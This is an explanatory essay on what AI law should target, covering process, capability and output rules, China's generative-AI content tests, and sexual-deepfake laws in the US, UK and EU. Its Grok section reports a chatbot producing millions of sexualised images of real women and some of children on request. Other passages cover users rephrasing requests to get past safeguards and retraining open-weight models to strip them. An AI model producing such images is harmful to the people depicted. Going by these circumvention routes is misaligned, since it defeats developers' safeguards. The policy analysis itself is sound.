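# What AI Law Should Target: Outputs, Capabilities or the Development Process

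## Three places where a law can attach

Laws about artificial intelligence differ in their target, the thing to which a legal rule attaches. Some govern what a system produces, such as a faked photograph or dangerous advice. Others apply because of what a model can do, whether or not it has ever done it. A third group governs how a company trains, tests, secures and releases its models. The choice of target largely determines which harms a law can address and what evidence a court or agency needs to apply it.

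American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the legal research institute LawAI. The press uses "AI legislation" for laws as different as Colorado's AI Act, which deals with biased decisions, and California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

### From training to harm

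Suppose an airline wants software to handle refunds. It starts with a model that another company trained by having a computer adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it was good at predicting missing words in text. Nobody trained the model to handle refunds. The airline then adds scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and permissions. Here the tools are the booking records and the payment system. Together, the model and scaffolding are a system. A system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human supervision is an AI agent.

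When a passenger writes in, the AI system produces an output, such as a reply explaining the refund policy, or takes an action, such as making a payment. If the reply is wrong or the payment goes to a fraudster, somebody loses money. A law could apply at any of these points.

| Link in the chain | Kind of rule | What such a rule might require |
|---|---|---|
| Training, testing, security, release | Process rule | The developer tests for dangerous abilities and protects the model from theft |
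| The finished model | Capability rule | The developer holds back a model that could help a novice make a weapon |
| The system in a particular job | Use-based rule | An employer checks its hiring software for discrimination |
| Text, images or other content | Output rule | The company labels generated images |
| Harm | Liability | Whoever is responsible compensates the victim |

The table has no separate row for actions an AI system takes, such as making a payment. A rule about text and images does not obviously cover a payment, and this uncertainty causes much of the difficulty with agents. A law can also apply to a company based on its revenue or research spending, which makes it an entity-based rule.

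EU law calls the two businesses in the example the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it professionally. A deployer that substantially modifies a system legally becomes a provider.

LawAI points out that rules near the top of the chain are blunter because the people there know less about what will happen at the bottom. A limit on computer chips slows medical research along with weapons research. People near the bottom have more context, which is needed to judge some harms. For example, whether a fake video is satire or deception depends on how people circulate it. Sexual images of children are harmful in any context, so a rule further up loses little by ignoring the circumstances.

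### Trigger and duty

A single law can have two targets because the trigger, which determines who the law covers, can differ from the duty, which is what the law requires of them. For example, a statute might require any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks. FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure how much computing went into training. The trigger here is the amount of computing, and the duty is to publish the framework.

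The trigger in this example is a proxy for capability, since more computing has tended to produce more capable models. The duty concerns the development process, and neither depends on outputs. If the company's model writes instructions for a poison, the company has not broken this law, and the law does not apply to a smaller developer whose model writes the same instructions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, similarly require large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Developers that do not comply face civil penalties.

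Critics of such a law often mistake an objection to its threshold for an objection to the duty it imposes, or the reverse. If a computing threshold goes out of date but the duty is still sensible, a legislature can change the number and keep the rest.

### What a regulator can see

Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution faced a similar choice long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage they reach. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules set a result and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules reach the planning stage: the firm has to study its own hazards, write procedures against them and check that the procedures work. (By "outputs" Coglianese and Lazer mean effects on society such as emissions and injuries, which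 is much wider than the text and images of an output rule.)

A performance standard is workable if the government can cheaply measure the result or something closely correlated with it. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, the government can work out a good method once and prescribe it. The case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds.

Meat inspection shows how a regulator comes to regulate the production process. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse every stage of production, find the points where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point and record what they did when a reading exceeded it. Plants choose their own limits and do not need approval in advance, but inspectors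 can read each plant's plan and records and take their own samples.

Frontier AI looks a lot like the meat plant. The worst accidents are too rare to provide a regular count of results to regulate by, and the technology changes too quickly for anyone to prescribe it. Output rules are the closest to performance standards and should work best where an inspector can recognise a forbidden output on sight. Capability rules are more awkward because, although they too set a standard of performance, they apply it to a test that stands in for the harm. They are therefore only as good as the correlation between the test and the harm.

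The weakness of management-based rules is that a firm may write a plan and change nothing. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to analyse their use and write a plan to reduce it, which a state-authorised planner must certify. The firm doesn't have to carry out the plan, and the public never sees it. Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to neglect costly plans unless the regulator finds a way to make them follow through. A legislature that requires an AI developer to write a safety framework must also decide whether to require the developer to follow it.

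*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible answer for frontier AI. It recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, and writing more specific rules as regulators learn. This advice rests on stated assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and information. The paper concedes that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer detailed rules from the start.

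### Before the harm or after it

All of these rules work ex ante, before harm occurs. The alternative is to wait and make the injurer pay, ex post. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when each is better. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations:

- Who knows more about the risk? If the firm does, liability lets it choose its own precautions, where a regulator might require the wrong ones.
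- Can the injurer pay? A firm has little financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets.
- Will anyone sue? A firm that expects to escape a lawsuit has the same weak incentive.
- What does each system cost to run? For very unlikely events the courts may be cheaper, as *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* explains, because writing and enforcing regulations takes time and money.

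For frontier AI, the factors on this list conflict. Developers know more than regulators, which favours liability. But an engineered pandemic would cause far more damage than any developer could pay for, and the victim of an automated scam may never learn which model wrote the message, so both cases favour regulation. Leaving very unlikely disasters to the courts costs little, but nobody could pay for the damage if one happened. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that either instrument can be better than the other, and that using them jointly is generally better. Management-based rules ease the conflict a little because they apply before harm occurs and still draw on what the firm knows.

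Liability can also deter too much. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) models firms whose activity, leaving aside the harm it does, is worth more to society than to the firms themselves. If such a firm has to pay for all the damage it causes, it will do less than society would want, because it collects only part of the benefit. Many people think AI developers are in that position. But under ex post liability, victims bear the losses first and then have to find the money and the proof to sue.

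### Use or development

The political argument is mostly about how far the law should reach beyond the use of AI into its development. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues that it should focus on use. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not restrict how hammers are made. Similarly, Congress did not regulate the internet's underlying protocols, and the law held people accountable for what they did with them. Perault thinks existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already cover most AI harms, and that training and resources for prosecutors would help more than new statutes. In this view, rules on development would burden startups that cannot afford teams of lawyers. Perault wrote the essay for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has a financial interest in the answer.

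The hammer analogy works well for harms where the police can find the user and a court can remedy the damage afterwards. Shavell would rely on liability in similar conditions. The analogy works poorly for an attack that kills thousands, and it leaves out past laws that regulated how products are made. After the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators began requiring firms to analyse and manage the hazards of their chemical processes, whatever customers later did with the products. The worry about startups is more serious, but it is largely about when the duty applies. A high enough threshold exempts small firms without changing the duty itself.

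Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, also want rules to follow use cases and impact, but for a different reason. A model built to score loan applications does one task, so an evaluator can test it against known outcomes. A general-purpose model may write children's stories in one place and legal briefs in another, with very different risks. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the computing used in training, which are a poor guide to harm. A computing threshold could cover a climate model and miss a misinformation bot that took little computing to train. Testing the model before release does not solve this problem, they argue, because benchmark performance is often only loosely related to what happens once people adapt the model and use it.

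They still accept that a law may rely on technical proxies if rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Their examples of where this might apply include bioweapons and sexual deepfakes. They also do not excuse developers, who keep control over the systems they release.

Bioweapons are also where the case for regulating development begins. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons why rules on use would miss the gravest risks:

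- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a developer may not find them before release.
- Safeguards on a released model can fail, because users keep looking for ways around them.
- Models spread. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the model, on several websites within a week.

A rule for hospitals or power stations does not apply to a terrorist using a copied model. "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) therefore proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. It suggested 10^26 FLOP of training compute as a first filter, but acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which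 such rules would cover and which could afford to comply more easily than a startup.

On the extreme risks, then, Wang and colleagues are closer to Anderljung and colleagues than their recommendations suggest. They still differ mainly on an empirical question, which is how much a test before release can reveal about harm after it. Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that no robust set of such tests existed. They also noted that a model's abilities grow with better tools even if the model stays the same, so a test of the model alone can become outdated without any retraining.

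Agents also weaken the argument for use-based rules, because it depends on there being an identifiable user. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, expects agents that serve many people at once, or that work from instructions too vague for a particular act to be attributed to anyone. Rules on products also miss models that a developer runs only inside its own company. Leicht would instead regulate inputs, including the companies that build the models, and accepts that this would bring more uncertainty and allow some near-term harms that stricter rules could have prevented. That is a lot to ask of the people harmed, but the point about internal use is hard to answer from Perault's side, since a model can be stolen or act outside its instructions before it has any customers.

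### Questions for any rule

Whatever a law's target, somebody has to apply it, and the practical questions are much the same each time.

An AI law must settle what to measure, who measures it and when. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely tied to harm. Harm is the right thing to measure, but it can't be measured until it happens. The developer has the best information but also a motive to interpret it favorably, while an agency may lack the staff or legal power to investigate. A measurement taken before release describes the model and its tools only as they were at that time.

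Companies may break a rule or find a legal way around it. LawAI notes that the certainty of being caught deters violations far more than the severity of the punishment. Wang and colleagues give an example of legal evasion from the EU, whose rules on genetically modified crops applied to one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed companies instead developed commercially useful crops by using radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, a method that the rules did not cover and that may be no safer. A developer could similarly stay just below a computing threshold if it can get the same abilities with less computation.

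## China's content rules for generative AI: testing outputs before launch

In July 2023 seven Chinese agencies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. The archive AGORA hosts an English text. The core rule, in Article 4, governs outputs. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, damages the country's image, promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, or spreads harmful falsehoods. Providers must also work against discrimination, respect copyright, privacy and reputation, and try to make answers more accurate.

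Article 9 makes the provider responsible for generated content as its producer, even though a user asked for it. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, take it down, retrain the model and report it to the regulator. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that builds a model and keeps it for internal use is exempt, which is the gap Leicht saw in rules that target products. Among the services covered, only those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. A general chatbot easily fits that description, and in practice companies file before they open one to the public.

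### Turning the bans into a test

Checking whether a model damages the country's image requires first deciding what counts as damage and how much is too much. In February 2024, a national standards committee, TC260, did both in a technical document called TC260-003. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with nearly the same figures, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

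Both texts divide the forbidden content into 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include subversion, terrorism and obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are grossly wrong answers and useless answers in sensitive services like medical information.

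The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14, and updates it monthly. It also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Then it draws samples:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
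|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |

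The 90 per cent threshold applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. People grade one sample and software grades another, and both must pass.

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score for content but be useless, so the refusal tests let it decline at most 15 of the 300 questions it ought to answer. Those questions must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model that refuses all of these risks failing the refusal test, and one whose answers damage the country's image loses marks on content, which leaves roughly the answers the state can accept.

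A provider can run the tests itself or hire someone else to run them. Under the 2024 document, it marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable, attaches evidence, and submits the report when it files. An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person responsible for legality. A filing does not automatically fail if the provider misses a target. The provider can show that another measure works equally well or explain how it plans to meet the target, and the overall result becomes "partially met".

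The legal force of the numbers also varies. In the 2025 standard, the 90 per cent mark is in the main text, while the sizes of the question banks and the refusal thresholds are in an appendix "for reference". The whole standard is only recommended, as the letters GB/T indicate, but its introduction presents it as support for filing and testing, so a provider that ignores it will have to explain why.

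### What a pass means

Suppose a provider draws 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, and the graders find forbidden content in 100 answers. The other 900 are clean, so the model exactly meets the 90% pass mark. If the graders had gone through the whole bank, the share of clean answers would very probably have been within about 1.3 percentage points of 90%, so the test is quite a good measure of how the model handles that bank.

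The test's failure rate of one in ten applies to questions from a safety-risk bank, which the 2025 standard defines as questions capable of making the model produce risky output. Most people ask a chatbot about things like dinner or homework, so the public may get forbidden answers at a different rate. Suppose a service answers ten million messages a day and one in 1,000 resembles a question from the bank. At the test's failure rate, the service would write 1,000 forbidden answers a day to those 10,000 messages. If the share were one in 100, it would write 10,000. The test doesn't measure that share or how often ordinary questions lead to forbidden answers.

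Live use differs from the test in two other ways, which have opposite effects. Filters on the finished service should stop some of the bad answers from reaching the public. But a determined user can keep rephrasing a request, so a model that passes the test may still eventually give a bad answer. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

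A single pass mark also lets a model concentrate its failures in a few risks. With the minimum of 50 questions per political risk, a model could give a forbidden answer to every question on terrorism, ethnic hatred, separatism and subversion and still pass, as long as it answered all the others acceptably. Those 200 failures would be exactly 10 per cent of a bank of 2,000. The minimums for all 31 risks add up to only 1,130 questions, so the provider can use the other 870 for subjects its model handles well. If the model gets all of those right, it can fail nearly 18 per cent of the compulsory questions and still pass.

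### From outputs back to training data

A provider cannot read every answer before a user does, but it can change the model, and the standard explains in detail how. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the provider samples it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, it checks the data again, with the same limit. It then filters all the data and runs the sampling tests in the table. The data can pass the manual check of 4,000 items even if 160 are bad.

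The 2024 document also bars providers from training on information that Chinese law blocks. A model can't describe an event that is missing from its training data, so these rules affect the information a model contains as well as what it will write. China finalised a separate standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data in April 2025, but CSET had not seen a full public copy of the final version when it published its translation of the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*.

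Once the service is running, providers must also screen what users type and employ people to monitor quality. In 2024 the committee told them to take action, such as suspending service, against anyone who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers set the number. Although the ban is on outputs, most of the compliance work is process duties: keeping records, training the staff who label data, filtering, and testing again after major updates.

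### The case for the standard, and the objections

The argument for this system is that it turns a vague law into a numerical target that can be tested before release. Coglianese and Lazer thought performance standards were workable where the government can measure the result cheaply, and a small team can grade 1,000 answers in days. The provider knows in advance roughly what will satisfy the regulator and can choose how to achieve it. The regulator can repeat the test. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped draft the 2025 standard, which suggests that the targets are achievable and perhaps not very demanding.

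The obvious objection is censorship. Much of the list protects the state from criticism, and American constitutional law would rule out most of the political items. This is an objection to the list more than to the method, since another country could use the same samples and pass marks to test for fraud or instructions for violence. But the method works worst on the political items. Two graders will usually agree on whether a text reveals a trade secret, but whether it harms the national image depends on what the authorities currently think. Counting such judgements to the nearest percentage point does not make them more precise.

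Training to the test is a problem whatever the test covers. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. That is sensible engineering, but if the same questions later decide whether the model passes, its score will rise even if it has learned little beyond them. Updating the questions monthly helps somewhat, but it would help more if a regulator tested the model with its own secret questions.

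CSET's translators find it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

The tests also do little to measure the gravest risks. Under the 2024 document, providers should pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help make malware or biological weapons, but none of these is among the 31 risks or has a pass mark. A model that could design a pathogen would still do well on the tests if it reliably declined to discuss it.

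### Labels, companions and agents

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, also regulate content but don't ban any. They require visible labels on AI-generated material and hidden ones in the file's metadata, so a regulator can check a file without judging what it depicts. That probably makes them easier to enforce than the list of bans. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) identifies labelling as a driver of tighter enforcement in 2026, and *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations.

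Rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, go further. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service or work assistants. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they repeat the familiar content bans and add one on encouraging suicide or self-harm. They also impose duties that a provider could breach even if its model never produced banned content. Providers may not foster emotional dependence or offer minors a virtual partner. If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also remind users after two hours of continuous use and may not prolong a conversation to stop them leaving, according to a commentary from the University of Cologne.

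The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, judged from the draft that China was moving well beyond its early focus on content controls. That seems right, and it makes measurement harder. Dependence develops over weeks, so a test of single questions will not find it. The rules set no pass rate for dependence and rely on easily counted measures, such as hours of use. They require a safety assessment before launch and another when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The highest fine in the rules themselves is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is very little for a large company.

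China's policy on AI agents deals mainly with permission. In May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies published policy opinions, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. An agent may not exceed what the user has authorised. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses are permissible and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. Office and entertainment agents are left to self-assessment and industry self-regulation. The opinions are instructions for future policy and contain no figures a tester could apply.

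Phones show the change most clearly. For models that run on a device, the 2025 standard requires software that checks generated content against a keyword list. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with pre-installed agents. 周 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, that the notice covers how agents use permissions and carry out tasks, and adds risk assessment to the process for approving devices for the network. It also promotes a system in which app developers declare whether they consent to agents operating their apps. Keyword checks don't address consent, because an agent can place an unwanted order without generating a prohibited word.

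The courts are moving in a similar direction. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which a provider is liable for harm from generative AI software only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the provider's duty of care. A court applying this would have to decide what precautions were reasonable for an agent with a given degree of autonomy, and there is no agreed test for that yet. A major Chinese standards body has started work on the problem. Its 90-page report maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to aisafetychina in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

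## Sexual deepfakes: one harm regulated at three points

The United States, Britain and the European Union all now have laws on one kind of output, sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent, though none of them has China's long list of forbidden content. American federal law punishes people who publish such images and makes platforms remove them. British and EU law also ban some of the tools that make them, and give developers reasons to build safeguards. Britain is also preparing to let authorised testers try to produce illegal images.

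### The Grok images

Most of these rules were not yet in force when the largest known episode began. On 29 December 2025 the social network X launched an image feature for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked Grok to put women in bikinis and pose them in sexual positions, and it posted the results. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them, or 41 per cent, sexualised women.

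The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated a higher figure of about three million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the centre extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. It estimated that 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children. That implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from 18,000 to 28,000. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January.

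Neither total is a count of illegal images. A reviewer can see that a picture is sexualised, but not whether the person in it consented, and legal definitions of an intimate image are often narrower than "sexualised".

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating whether the images broke local laws. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, opened a formal investigation, according to Holder, a solicitor. Sharing a fake intimate image was already a crime in Britain. Creating or requesting one became a crime only on 6 February 2026, according to Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent*, although Parliament had passed the law in 2025. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to produce images of people undressed.

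### Taking images down

President Trump signed the American law, the Take It Down Act, on 19 May 2025, before the episode. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing a nonconsensual intimate image, whether authentic or synthetic, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). That wording easily covers a man who posts a fake of his former partner, but it fits Grok less well, because a user typed the request and a company's automated account published the result. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that asking for the image amounted to publishing it, or that somebody at the company knew.

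The other half of the Act places a duty on platforms, meaning websites, apps and online services that give users a forum for their own content. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, a platform must remove an image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, and each violation can cost it $53,088. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026.

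The FTC has opened a website for complaints, and its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) says it is monitoring compliance and investigating violations. It has also sent warning letters to companies. Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement* lists X among the recipients.

Few AI rules are as easy to apply. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* notes that the FTC can check a platform's site for the required notice. To prove a failure to remove an image, the FTC needs only one complaint showing that the request was valid and the image is still live. Nobody has to examine a model or work out which one made the image.

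Britain has had its own 48-hour rule since 29 June 2026. The clause that Baroness Levitt, a minister, moved in the Lords requires "proportionate systems and processes" for taking down reported images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). A single late removal therefore probably doesn't prove a breach, though it could in the United States. The British duty also covers copies that the platform identifies as substantially the same, while Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026) describes the American duty as covering identical copies. Under either law, a new fake generated in a different pose is a new image, which the victim may have to report separately.

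The main objection to such deadlines is that platforms will remove too much. Leaving up a reported image risks a large penalty, while deleting a lawful one mostly risks annoying a user, so the safest policy is to delete whatever anyone reports. That invites false notices, since a stranger could claim to be the person in a news photograph or in pornography made by consenting adults, and 48 hours leaves little time to check. In the United States this is also a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment protects much of what platforms might delete to avoid penalties.

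British law deals with part of this. Anyone who reports an image must give contact details and declare in good faith that they are its subject or are acting for the subject. The platform need not remove the image if it considers that the image isn't intimate or that the report came from anyone else. But the Act's fast complaints procedure is only for people who reported an image, so someone whose lawful picture was removed has to use the ordinary procedure.

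Defenders of a short deadline can also reply that removing a legitimate image by mistake is less harmful than leaving an intimate one up. A platform can restore a holiday photograph, but an intimate image left up for a week may have spread to sites the victim will never find. This is a good answer for most private pictures but a weaker one for news, which loses its value within days. The amount of over-removal depends on how many false requests platforms receive and how many of them they grant. The FTC suggests giving every request a reference number, which would make the counting easier.

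### Banning the tool

A duty to remove images does not restrict the software that makes them. After the Grok episode, Britain and the EU both targeted that software, and had to decide how to treat an image model that also has many innocent uses.

Ministers proposed the British offence in late February 2026, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), and it took effect on 29 June. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A company's directors are also liable if they consented to or connived in the offence.

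The offence covers a general-purpose model only if a reasonable person, knowing all the circumstances, would consider that the company supplied it for that use. An app advertised as a way to undress classmates is clearly covered. Grok probably would not have been covered on the day the feature launched, but after two weeks of public complaints the answer is less obvious. A company whose model is covered can still defend itself by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people making such images without consent. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police non-statutory guidance on the offence.

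The EU took longer. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents member states, and the Parliament each added a version in March 2026. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

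It prohibits providers from putting an AI system on the market in two cases. In one, the system's intended purpose is to generate intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The other case covers general-purpose models, and it has several parts:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
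- A user can get them without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A professional user, or deployer, breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is not a deployer, so national criminal law governs that case.

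Neither law bans a capability alone. The EU regulation expressly leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to generate such images. It could hardly do otherwise, since a model that can edit clothes and draw bodies realistically already has most of that ability. In the EU's second case, having the capability triggers a duty to have safeguards, so the rule is partly about process. The British defence of reasonable steps has a similar effect.

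The EU's wording also leaves out many of the images that caused the outcry. It covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partial nudity where intimate parts stay covered. On its face, that excludes most edits that put a woman in a bikini. The estimates counted a broader category of images, so it is unknown how many of the three million would have met the definition. For those that would have, the outcome looks clearly foreseeable and reproducible, since ordinary users obtained sexualised images in enormous numbers by asking Grok for them.

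The argument would then be about whether the safeguards were adequate. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Unlike the Chinese standard, the regulation sets no pass mark. Safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of three million images would still have let 30,000 through, and it is unclear from the text whether that is a sufficient reduction.

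### Testing for something illegal to make

To show that its safeguards work, a developer has to try to get past them. Chatbot developers in China do this by asking political questions and grading the answers. But a tester who gets past a safeguard against sexual images of children has illegally made an indecent image of a child, and saving it as evidence adds the offence of possession. British law has no general exception for good intentions. The UK government said it was changing the law because developers could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked.

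Testers can avoid the problem with adults by using photographs of volunteers who consent, but nobody can give that consent for a child. The problem also depends on which act the law forbids. A ban on publishing, like the American one, does not affect a test whose results stay in the laboratory, but a ban on creating or possessing the image does.

Britain's solution is to let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, a power in force since 29 June 2026. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, as possible testers. The government originally wanted the power only for investigating child abuse image generators. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes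 its extension to extreme pornography and nonconsensual intimate images. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it.

The power permits testing but does not require it, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can do may choose not to test. The threat of prosecution over an undressing tool gives developers some reason to test, since a company that never did would struggle to prove that it took all reasonable steps. They have less reason to test for child abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying a child abuse image generator, with up to five years in prison, but it covers only things "made or adapted" for that use. The UK government's factsheet on the Act, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the target as models optimised to create such material, so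 an ordinary image model that can produce it by accident is probably outside the offence. In July 2026 the government had still not brought the offence into force.

EU law instead allows for testing through defences in national law. Its ban on child abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a defence for acting with a legitimate right, and the regulation's example is red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. A tester's legal position may therefore vary between member states.

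### When the help arrives

| | Removal duty | Ban on tools | Safeguards and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The victim, then the platform | The maker or supplier, then police or a regulator | The developer |
| Speed in one case | Up to 48 hours after a valid request | As long as an investigation takes | Immediate, if the safeguard works |
| Victim gets help | After publication | Before, if the tool disappears in time | Before the image exists |
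| Open-weight models | Covers images from any model | Reaches suppliers and hosts, but cannot recall copies | Works best before release, and users can undo it |

The removal duty suits a single image posted by a former partner but works poorly when images are produced in bulk. At 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have produced about 550,000 more in the 48 hours a platform has to deal with one request. Victims also have to find the images before they can ask for removal. Britain is shifting some of that searching to platforms. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) describes new Ofcom rules that would make large platforms look for child abuse images not yet in any database, though only in content that users share publicly. The rules start in February 2027 if Parliament approves.

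Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case for rules on tools and safeguards. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter overnight, as X could with Grok, but one that has published the weights cannot change the copies people already have. The EU therefore asks only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. The EU's second case covers only what users can do without significant technical modification, so the work needed to remove the safeguards also matters. If a few hours of retraining counts as significant, the original developer may not be in breach, but the person who retrained the model and offers it as an undressing tool is.

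British law covers that person by including the word "adapts". It also covers websites that store such models for users, but only if the operator learns what a file is and fails to remove it promptly. Possessing an undressing tool is not an offence under that section, although possessing a child abuse image generator will be.

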